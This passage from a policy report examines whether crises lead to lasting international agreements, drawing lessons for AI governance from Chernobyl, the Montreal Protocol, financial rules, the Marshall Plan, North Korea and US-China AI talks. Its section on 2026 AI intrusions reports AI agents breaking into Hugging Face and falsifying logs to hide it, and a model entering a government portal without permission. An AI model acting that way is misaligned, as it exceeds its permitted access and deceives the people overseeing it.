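The ozone case met all five. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, after the UN Environment Programme had brought governments together on the subject. The chemical company DuPont was working on substitutes for the gases responsible, and the Reagan administration supported strong rules despite its general dislike of regulation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later added a fund for poorer members. But scientists had first warned of the danger in 1974, so the hole sped up work that had already taken a decade.

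COVID-19 caused far more harm across borders than any nuclear accident. But the United States and China spent the first year blaming each other, and governments still dispute where the virus came from.

The hypothetical blackout at the start of this report would cause widespread harm. Investigators could perhaps show what had gone wrong if the developer kept good records and shared them. There would probably be no body like the IAEA, which in 1986 was nearly thirty years old and had members from both Cold War blocs. The UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI are new and have no inspectors. Governments also have not agreed on a remedy, although MIRI's draft agreement could serve as a starting text.

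These conditions are plausible but difficult to test. Observers may recognise only after an agreement that governments had compatible aims, in which case that condition explains very little. Five conditions that can each be met or unmet also allow 32 combinations, and historians have studied far fewer crises than that in detail. An incident isn't always necessary for cooperation, either. Governments agreed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without a prior disaster in either place.

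People who study such crises tend to choose famous ones, which can make a condition look much more important than it is. Suppose ten out of 100 serious accidents led to agreements, and an international body was ready in eight of those ten and in 60 of the other 90. Having a body ready would then raise the chance of an agreement from 6 per cent (2 out of 32) to 12 per cent (8 out of 68).

Now suppose people remember all ten successes but only ten of the failures, mostly those that became notorious because nobody was in charge. Only three of these ten failures had a body ready. Among the remembered cases, having a body ready seems to raise the chance of an agreement from 22 per cent (2 out of 9) to 73 per cent (8 out of 11). Preparation still helps in this example, but much less than the remembered cases suggest.

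### The case for preparing institutions

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that a crisis can be an opening for AI governance. It compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic to identify what distinguishes an effective response to a crisis from an ineffective one.

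According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and to Basel III, a set of international banking rules. WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers for ransom, spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Governments responded by strengthening their national cyber authorities, and the attack helped clarify which behaviour in cyberspace they consider unacceptable. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

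They conclude that governance after a crisis works best when governments can use institutions, expertise and monitoring systems they already have. The financial case supports this well. In 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia, the G7 countries set up the Financial Stability Forum. Ten years later, the leaders of the G20, a larger group of major economies, gave it more members, a broader mandate and a new name.

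COVID-19 is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) was more than seventy years old and had binding health regulations and a worldwide system for reporting outbreaks. Few fields had prepared as much on paper. Existing institutions may therefore help only when the main powers are willing to work through them, and that willingness is the hardest condition to observe in advance.

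The three crises also come from different fields and differ in many ways besides preparation. Banks wanted confidence restored and needed governments to do it, but no comparable industry wanted strict rules after WannaCry. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that past crises have often led to some kind of governance, but not reliably to good governance.

To prepare for an incident, they recommend that governments write treaty frameworks they can adopt quickly afterwards, including agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They also recommend that national AI safety institutes have formal powers to act in a crisis, that engineers develop ways to shut down a dangerous model, and that diplomats and experts build private channels of communication like the "red phones" of the Cold War.

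These steps would make an agreement quicker and easier to reach, and probably better designed. They would do less to keep in a government that joined in alarm and regrets it three years later, because none of the steps in the study's summary offers it payment or protection for staying. A treaty written in advance might make that problem worse if governments took only a few weeks to sign terms they would otherwise have examined for years.

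### What remained five and ten years later

Where governments reached an agreement, the institutions and the less demanding duties generally lasted, while the more demanding rules weakened. Both Chernobyl conventions were in force five years after the accident, although the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Russia took over the Soviet obligations. By the end of 1996, ten years after the accident, the Convention on Nuclear Safety was also in force, and its members had agreed to submit reports on their plants for others to review. Officials responsible for the two Chernobyl conventions were still meeting in 2022.

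However, a government with something to hide could stay in the convention and tell its neighbours little. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied having had an accident there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to hurt anyone, so Russia may have had no legal duty to report them.

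The participation condition explains why states have stayed in the conventions. A member gives up almost nothing and gains a right to warnings and a procedure for requesting help, so S, the value of staying, is higher than D, the value of leaving, even without aid or security guarantees. The conventions show that an agreement can last more than thirty years after the alarm that produced it has faded, but they offer little evidence about whether an agreement would last if its limits cost a member $3.2bn a year.

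The rules that followed the financial crisis are a better guide because they did impose costs. Basel III requires banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses if loans go bad. Banks dislike this because it lowers their returns. The Financial Stability Board is not based on a treaty, and its charter creates no legal obligations. It relies on public reports and reviews by fellow members. Ten years after its founding, no member country had left, and most had put the main bank capital rules into effect.

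The last part of Basel III, which regulators agreed in December 2017, has fared worse. Banks were due to start applying it in January 2022, but regulators postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Britain then delayed most of its version until January 2027, and American regulators proposed a strict version in 2023 but retreated when banks objected. Each country could avoid the burden of the rules by delaying them, without leaving the agreement.

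American domestic law followed a similar course. Ten years after the crisis, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50bn to $250bn. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209bn in assets, collapsed in 2023. Its failure had several causes, and some of the rules Congress relaxed might not have prevented it had they stayed in force. Even so, the change is a clear case of a government loosening limits after memories of a crisis had faded.

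WannaCry produced even fewer binding commitments. The United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months after the attack. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with making norms clearer, but those norms did not change North Korea's behaviour. In February 2025, the FBI held North Korea responsible for stealing about $1.5bn from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

The COVID-19 pandemic led to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which contains an economic assurance of the kind some people want for AI. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members meet, decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and set a deadline of May 2024, which negotiators missed. In the committee vote, 124 countries supported the agreement, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The Assembly then adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency.

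Even then, the Assembly left the hardest part, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system, for an annex. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries wanted firm promises because they had shared samples before and received little. Richer countries with large drug companies worried about the obligations those companies would face.

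The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The Assembly asked for the annex to be ready by May 2026. Even if negotiators had met that date, the exchange would have had no legal force more than six years after the emergency began.

The promise of benefits was meant to attract poorer countries, but its details became the main obstacle to completing the agreement. This fits Fearon's finding that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. An AI agreement that relies on shared benefits could be delayed in the same way. Governments could avoid the delay by signing first and settling the benefits later, as the Assembly partly did. Poorer members would then have to trust that the benefits would follow, even as the alarm that gave them bargaining power faded.

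Some cooperation on health did advance faster. In 2024 the WHO's members amended the existing health regulations, and most of the amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. But the United States rejected them, and it had announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. The WHO lost its largest donor when the withdrawal took effect in January 2026, about six years after the emergency began.

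### AI intrusions in 2026

By 2026 AI had caused incidents of its own. In several, *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered computers without permission. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July.

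In June, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for health statistics during internal training and testing, according to the company's account, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients.

Under the definition used here, whether these incidents were serious depends partly on how governments reacted. They did far less damage than any of the earlier crises, apart from Three Mile Island's effects abroad. But they showed that an AI system could break into a foreign government's computers without anyone ordering an attack. An official who discovers such a break-in cannot easily tell whether it was an accident or espionage.

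Judged by the five conditions, the intrusions gave only a weak push toward an agreement. Attribution was unusually good, but it depended heavily on the developer's willingness to investigate itself and publish the results. The harm in the Australian case crossed a border but was too small to give many governments a shared interest. No international body was ready to take up the matter. President Trump said at the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

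### The talks between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers nevertheless agreed to talk, but the order of events suggests that the intrusions did not start these discussions. In 2024 the Biden administration sent a large delegation to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side dismissed the risk of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thinks that China naturally regards American proposals to limit any capability as a trap.

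That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but that it did not seem particularly interested. The talks lapsed without any dispute over compliance with this narrow agreement.

In May 2026 the two governments discussed reviving the talks. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that officials and others in the industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Fear of what a model could do therefore brought the governments back to talks about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's confirmation on 19 May that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue.

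The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May he did not think the two countries would be holding discussions if China were ahead in the race. If he is right, the talks depend on the US lead, and losing it could end them even if both governments still feared accidents.

The first round took place in September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry placed it within the two countries' regular trade consultations. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the result in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own version the next day.

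ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are very similar. Each government agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The U.S. promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China promised one in November.

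Neither passage obliges a government to report anything. The Convention on Early Notification, by contrast, requires a state to warn of releases that could matter for another state's radiological safety. Whether a release met that threshold was open to dispute in 2017, but other governments could base their arguments on it. The Convention also lists what a state must disclose, including the accident's time, place and probable cause.

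The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent's prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but that the audience should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not mention testing or human authority as subjects for the talks.

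A week after the speech, neither government had announced who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what the recipient of an alert should do. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

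### Which incidents would a government report?

Experts have suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

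In 2026, Triolo's threshold would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and Chan's probably would not have. It is unclear whether either would have covered the Australian portal, since Australia is not a party to the arrangement. A channel between two countries can help them avoid misunderstanding each other, but everyone else still has to learn of an incident from the developer.

A clear threshold would not remove the temptation to keep quiet. Suppose an AI agent developed in one country breaks into a network in the other. Admitting this would do the first government 10 units of harm, in arbitrary units, through embarrassment and what the report revealed about its technology. If it stays silent and the other government discovers the intruder, that government may mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and the expected harm to the first government is 50. Silence therefore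 carries less expected harm for the first government whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent.

The Soviet government faced a similar choice in April 1986 and acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. An AI incident may leave nothing for other countries to detect. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes deliberate attacks using AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A laboratory's staff might be the only people who know about an accident or unexpected behaviour, so their government would have little reason to report it to a rival.

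Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because otherwise it might not know that it had anything to disclose. He also thinks that how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. If better protection reduced the loss from reporting from 10 to 5, a government would gain from staying silent only when the chance of discovery was below 10 per cent. Better detection would also discourage silence by raising that chance.

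### An early test

The talks have already continued through one dispute over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting pledged closer cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. In 2024, by contrast, Chinese complaints about export controls dominated the discussion.

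The arrangement still requires little of either side. China does not have to give up any research in return for the talks, and the United States did not have to sell it any chips. Like the Chernobyl conventions, the channel may survive mainly because neither government would gain much by leaving it, so the talks are not necessarily a sign that shared fear of AI has become stronger than the rivalry.

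Bessent also announced a more ambitious understanding after the Shenzhen meeting, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise could matter a great deal to a government that feared a sudden AI-enabled attack. However, VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's published account included only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

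Governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl. Five months from the attack on Hugging Face would be mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. If governments take longer this time, that would not prove that AI incidents cannot lead to agreements, because the intrusions of 2026 did much less harm than Chernobyl. The channel's creation suggests that governments may take an easy precaution without waiting for a catastrophe. It does not yet show whether they would accept limits on AI after a catastrophe, or keep to them for ten years.

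Because the arrangement is part of the trade talks, disputes unrelated to AI could also disrupt it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. If the truce collapses in January, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs. But the link could help as long as trade relations are good, because a government that values the truce has an additional reason to keep the dialogue going.

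Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has about two years left in office, and the type shift problem will arise when he leaves, if not before. The 2024 dialogue did not continue under the next American president, and the two September statements contain no commitment that would stop a new president from abandoning the current dialogue.

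## Has economic aid kept states in international agreements?

Limits on AI, unlike the new channel between Washington and Beijing, could cost a member billions of dollars a year. Governments have several times used aid to bring other states into demanding agreements, and four cases show when the money helped.

### The Marshall Plan

In June 1947 George Marshall, the American Secretary of State, offered to help Europe recover from the Second World War if European governments first agreed among themselves on what they needed. From 1948 to 1951 the United States sent about $13bn, mostly as grants, to sixteen countries and western Germany. Many people regard the plan as one of the most effective American aid programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*.

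The Marshall Plan was expensive for the United States, taking about 1.1 per cent of its output while the plan ran. The AI package for thirty members described earlier would take about 0.25 per cent of its donors' output. Marshall aid was smaller for the recipients than its reputation suggests. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen, in *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* (1991), put it at less than 3 per cent of the recipients' combined national income and less than a fifth of their investment.

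Suppose the aid came to 2.5 per cent of the recipients' income a year, and their governments invested all of it. After four years they would have had extra capital worth a tenth of a year's income. If that capital earned 10 per cent a year, it would have raised their output by 1 per cent. Their output actually rose by about a third between 1947 and 1951.

DeLong and Eichengreen therefore give most of the credit to the conditions. These required structural adjustment, or economic reform in return for aid. Each recipient promised the United States that it would steady its currency, control its budget and remove barriers to trade. Recipients also had to match their grants with deposits of their own currency in a special account, and could spend that money only with American approval. This gave American officials a say over roughly twice as much money as Congress had voted. In France, they delayed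 releases from the account to press the government to reduce its deficit.

The recipients also had to plan together. They founded the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, in which each government examined the others' requests and together they proposed how to divide the first year's aid. The arguments were so bitter that they left the second year's division to two officials and afterwards kept the shares more or less fixed.

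Not everyone accepts that the conditions mattered so much. The historian Alan Milward argued that aid had little direct effect on growth and that the United States could not rebuild Europe to its own blueprint (summarised in Crafts 2011). DeLong and Eichengreen agree that the direct effect on growth was small, but Milward's second point is a problem for their argument, because conditions achieve little if recipients can ignore them. Britain, for instance, resisted American pressure for closer European integration and used most of its special account to pay off government debt. The conditions probably worked best where a government already wanted the reforms and could use American pressure to defeat its opponents at home.

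Congress approved Marshall Plan money one year at a time, and the administration could stop shipments to a country that broke its promises. It also used that power for purposes unrelated to recovery. In March 1948, Secretary of State George Marshall warned that Italy would lose its aid if voters chose a communist government. That December, after the Netherlands attacked the Indonesian republic, the United States suspended the aid meant for the Dutch colony there. The Dutch gave up sovereignty over Indonesia a year later, though they also faced a guerrilla war and pressure from the UN.

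No country that received Marshall Plan aid left the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) while the aid lasted. The OEEC continued for a decade after the aid ended and became the OECD in 1961. But its members also feared the Soviet Union, and most of them joined NATO in 1949, so it is hard to say how long aid alone would have kept them in the organisation.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

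Marshall's offer was formally open to the Soviet Union and its neighbours. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to Paris in late June 1947 with a large team of advisers, which suggests that Moscow was at least considering the offer. He wanted each government to draw up its own list of needs and the United States to say how much it would pay. Britain and France insisted on a joint programme, which would have required the Soviet Union to disclose the state of its economy and let other governments comment on its plans. Molotov also objected to using German resources for the recovery before the victors had settled what Germany owed them. He left on 2 July.

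The Czechoslovak government, which included communists, had already accepted an invitation to the next conference. Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow on 9 July, and the government withdrew its acceptance the next day. Poland had also shown interest but declined. Stalin seems to have feared that American money would draw eastern Europe's trade and governments towards the West.

The joint planning requirement made the plan work in western Europe, but Soviet leaders found it intolerable. In terms of the participation condition, the offer raised A, the value of the assurance, but joint planning lowered S, the value of membership itself.

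Some historians suspect that American officials intended the Soviet Union to refuse the Marshall Plan. George Kennan, whose State Department staff worked on the offer, expected the Soviet Union's neighbours either to refuse the conditions or to stop directing their economies exclusively towards Moscow. Congress might also have rejected the whole plan if much of the money had gone to Stalin. As with the Baruch Plan a year earlier, the evidence fits both a sincere offer with unacceptable terms and an offer that American officials were happy to see refused.

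The result was two blocs. In 1949 the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own economic organisation, Comecon, and trade between the two halves of Europe shrank. American aid strengthened cooperation among states that already leaned towards the United States, but it did not preserve an order that included both sides. Donors of AI compute could face the same difficulty if they asked recipients to open their books in return. A poor country might welcome foreign auditors in a data centre that foreigners had paid for, but China probably would not.

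### The Multilateral Fund

The fund attached to the Montreal Protocol is better evidence for the economic view, because its money helped bring in countries that had opposed the donors. The 1987 treaty required members to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, stayed out. They expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerators and saw no reason for those refrigerators to cost more because of a problem that richer countries had caused.

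In London in June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, had clashed with the United States and other industrial countries during the talks. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that she then announced she would urge her government to join the protocol. China had made a similar announcement the day before. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members had an incentive to recruit the two countries, because the fund's first budget of $160m could rise by up to $80m if large developing countries joined.

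The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty, less any savings. Suppose a locally owned refrigerator factory spends $1m on equipment that works without CFCs. Its new coolant costs an extra $150,000 a year, which the fund covers for two years, and the new equipment saves $100,000 in total. The fund would pay $1.2m. If investors from a rich country owned a quarter of the factory, it would pay $0.9m. The fund also does not pay to convert CFC equipment installed after July 1995. Without that rule, a company could install CFC equipment just to be paid to replace it.

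A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects. If its members cannot agree, a decision needs a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. The fund pays for the largest projects in stages. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150m over about ten years to close its CFC factories, with each year's payment depending on an audit of the previous year's production.

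Every three years, an expert panel estimates what developing countries will need, and the treaty's members then set a new budget. The budgets from 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2bn, according to Multilateral Fund figures. That is roughly what the Marshall Plan spent in two years, if neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

### Aid or trade restrictions?

China and India faced trade pressure as well as financial pressure. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Members later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and restricted trade in products such as refrigerators. The OECD describes this use of trade restrictions as novel. If India had stayed outside the treaty, an Indian company that hoped to sell refrigerators abroad would have lost most of its market.

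This makes it hard to tell what the fund achieved by itself. Suppose joining would cost a country 100, staying out would cost it 60 in lost trade, and the fund offers it 50. The country would join if it faced the trade restrictions and received the aid, but not with either alone, so supporters of either could truthfully call it decisive.

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations between developed and developing countries that produced the fund and guidelines on transferring technology. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the fund pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify. Scott Barrett gives much more weight to the trade restrictions. The timing somewhat favours the fund, since the restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987 and China and India changed their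 position within days of the deal on money. But the import ban had taken effect only that January, so they had not yet felt its full cost.

Another 17 countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, although some of them might have joined anyway.

### Paying less than the estimated need

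The fund has kept its members even though it has often paid far less than they said they needed. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* reported in 1997 that India's programme would cost about $1.6bn. The fund had approved about $24m for India in four years. Down To Earth put the amount India had received at about $40m, or 2.5 per cent of the estimated cost.

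India did not leave the treaty, which gave developing countries extra time, so India's main deadlines were more than a decade away. Substitutes also became cheaper. In addition, a government that expects someone else to pay has a reason to give a high estimate of the cost.

Some donors were unreliable from the beginning. At a 1992 meeting, one speaker complained that a great many countries had not paid their contributions (the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*).

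The latest budget shows how donors behave almost forty years after the original alarm. The treaty now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that, before members met in Kigali in November 2026, the expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230bn and $1.692bn for 2027–29. Members settled on $695m, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and $335m of that was money left over from earlier budgets. The total is a little over half of the panel's lower estimate and 28 per cent below the previous budget.

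The shortfall is less alarming than it looks because the fund still had money it had not managed to spend. The Secretariat calls the new package adequate. But a government that had planned its air-conditioning industry around the panel's estimate would now have to lower its own estimate of q, the probability that promised aid will arrive.

Donors may find it easier to continue because the need should eventually shrink. The estimates reported by allAfrica fall to between $600m and $700m for 2033–35, by which time many of the factories will have changed their equipment and will not need to do so again.

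### Compliance with the Montreal Protocol

No state has left the Montreal Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat says the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have also met their first targets under the newer limits on HFCs. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, which sets those limits, according to allAfrica.

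The treaty has also survived a member's open failure to comply. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline for developed countries. Other members limited Russia's CFC exports, and international donors outside the fund paid to close its factories, which stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

Secret violations have been a harder problem. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. At least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase came from eastern China, according to measurements in South Korea and Japan. The fund had paid China to end that production, but payment in stages works only for factories that auditors know about, and the audits had not revealed the new ones. Emissions fell again after the discovery led the Chinese authorities to act.

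Something similar may be happening with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release when they make a common coolant. The atmosphere contains more of it than governments' reports can explain. At Kigali, members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

Payment can encourage the harm it is meant to stop. Under a separate climate scheme, companies in China, India and elsewhere earned valuable credits for destroying the same gas, HFC-23, and some appear to have made more of the coolant so that they would have more waste gas to destroy. A simple defence is a cut-off date like the Multilateral Fund's 1995 one. An AI agreement could refuse to compensate members for any data centre they started after a fixed date, so that nobody could profit by building one and then threatening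 to use it.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed spent fuel from a reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs, and the Clinton administration considered attacking the site. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the plant that could separate the plutonium, and to stop building two larger reactors. It also agreed to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and let inspectors monitor the freeze.

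In return, North Korea would receive two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States also promised to move towards normal relations and to give formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

The reactors would cost about $4.6bn, of which South Korea agreed to pay 70 per cent and Japan promised $1bn. The United States paid for most of the oil, spending about $400m by 2002. The agreement divided the reactor project into stages. Donors would deliver the most important nuclear parts only after inspectors had accounted for North Korea's past plutonium production, and North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new ones were complete.

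The project soon fell behind. Weeks after the signing, Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress, which had to approve the oil money every year, and oil deliveries were often late. Disputes over the contract and a North Korean submarine that ran aground in South Korea caused further delay. Builders did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, and a year later the project was only about a third complete.

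Delay reduces the value of aid even if it eventually arrives. Suppose the reactors would be worth 100 to North Korea on the day they began to work, and each year of waiting cut their remaining value by a tenth. In 1994, they would have been worth about 39 if due in nine years and about 21 if due in fifteen.

North Korea had meanwhile obtained centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Enriched uranium offered a second route to a bomb, and the inspectors at Yongbyon were not looking for it. In October 2002 American officials confronted the North Koreans in Pyongyang and said afterwards that the North Koreans had admitted to having an enrichment programme. North Korea later denied admitting it.

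The consortium running the project stopped delivering the oil after the November shipment. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and prepared to restart its reactor, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Each side says the other broke the agreement first. The Bush administration pointed out that North Korea had promised to stay in the NPT and to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment. North Korea replied that the reactors were years late, that relations were still hostile and that it had never received the promised security assurances in a satisfactory form. President Bush had also named North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002.

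The American complaint about enrichment seems stronger than the complaint about the late reactor, because 2003 was only a target date and a secret weapons programme is more serious than a delay. But American intelligence agencies later said they were less confident about how far the enrichment programme had progressed. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant, which proved that the programme existed by then but not how advanced it had been in 2002.

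The agreement nevertheless halted plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, as inspectors confirmed. North Korea also never finished the two reactors it had been building, which the CIA estimated in 2002 could have yielded about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for several dozen bombs.

Stopping the oil punished North Korea for its secret programme, but it also ended the only regular payment North Korea received for the freeze, which inspectors could observe. Donors could have kept paying while they negotiated over enrichment, though this might have rewarded North Korea for cheating. The threat to stop the oil was also weaker than it looked, because China supplied a roughly similar amount of crude oil and did not want the North Korean government to collapse.

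### Civilian nuclear assistance

The NPT contains an economic assurance. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. States without nuclear weapons received this promise in return for not acquiring them. The treaty does not specify an amount of aid. The IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme with a core budget of roughly €100m a year, and governments and companies also supply reactors, fuel and training directly.

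Membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been very stable. By 2025, North Korea was the only state to have announced its withdrawal. Access to civilian nuclear technology probably explains little of this stability, because many members have no nuclear power and little interest in it. States outside the treaty can also sometimes obtain the technology. India refused to join and tested bombs, but in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to let it buy civilian nuclear technology.

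In 1974, India tested its first nuclear device, showing that civilian nuclear aid could help a state build a bomb. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether that was typical in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Comparing countries year by year, and allowing for factors such as wealth and military threats, he found that those with more agreements were more likely to begin a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced a threat to their security. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, was associated with a higher risk. Fuhrmann argues that such help makes a weapons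 programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will succeed.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied data on the IAEA's own aid projects since 1972. They looked separately at projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and found that countries receiving this kind of help were significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This finding is more awkward for supporters of the treaty because the IAEA also inspects the countries it aids.

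Both studies have to account for the possibility that governments ask for nuclear help because they already want a bomb. Suppose ten countries out of 100 secretly want one. Half of those ten will start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them, and none of the other 90 will. Eight of the ten obtain civilian help, as do 32 of the other 90. Four of the 40 recipients will then start a programme, or 10 per cent, compared with one of the 60 other countries, or less than 2 per cent. Recipients are six times as likely to start a programme, even though the help had no effect.

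Researchers can account for states' motives only as far as they can measure them. Nuclear weapons programmes are also rare, so a few doubtful cases can change the result. In a published exchange with Fuhrmann in 2010, critics including Christoph Bluth argued that motives explain such programmes better than access to civilian technology does. Matthew Kroenig gives more weight to sensitive assistance, such as help with bomb designs or enrichment plants, than to ordinary civilian projects.

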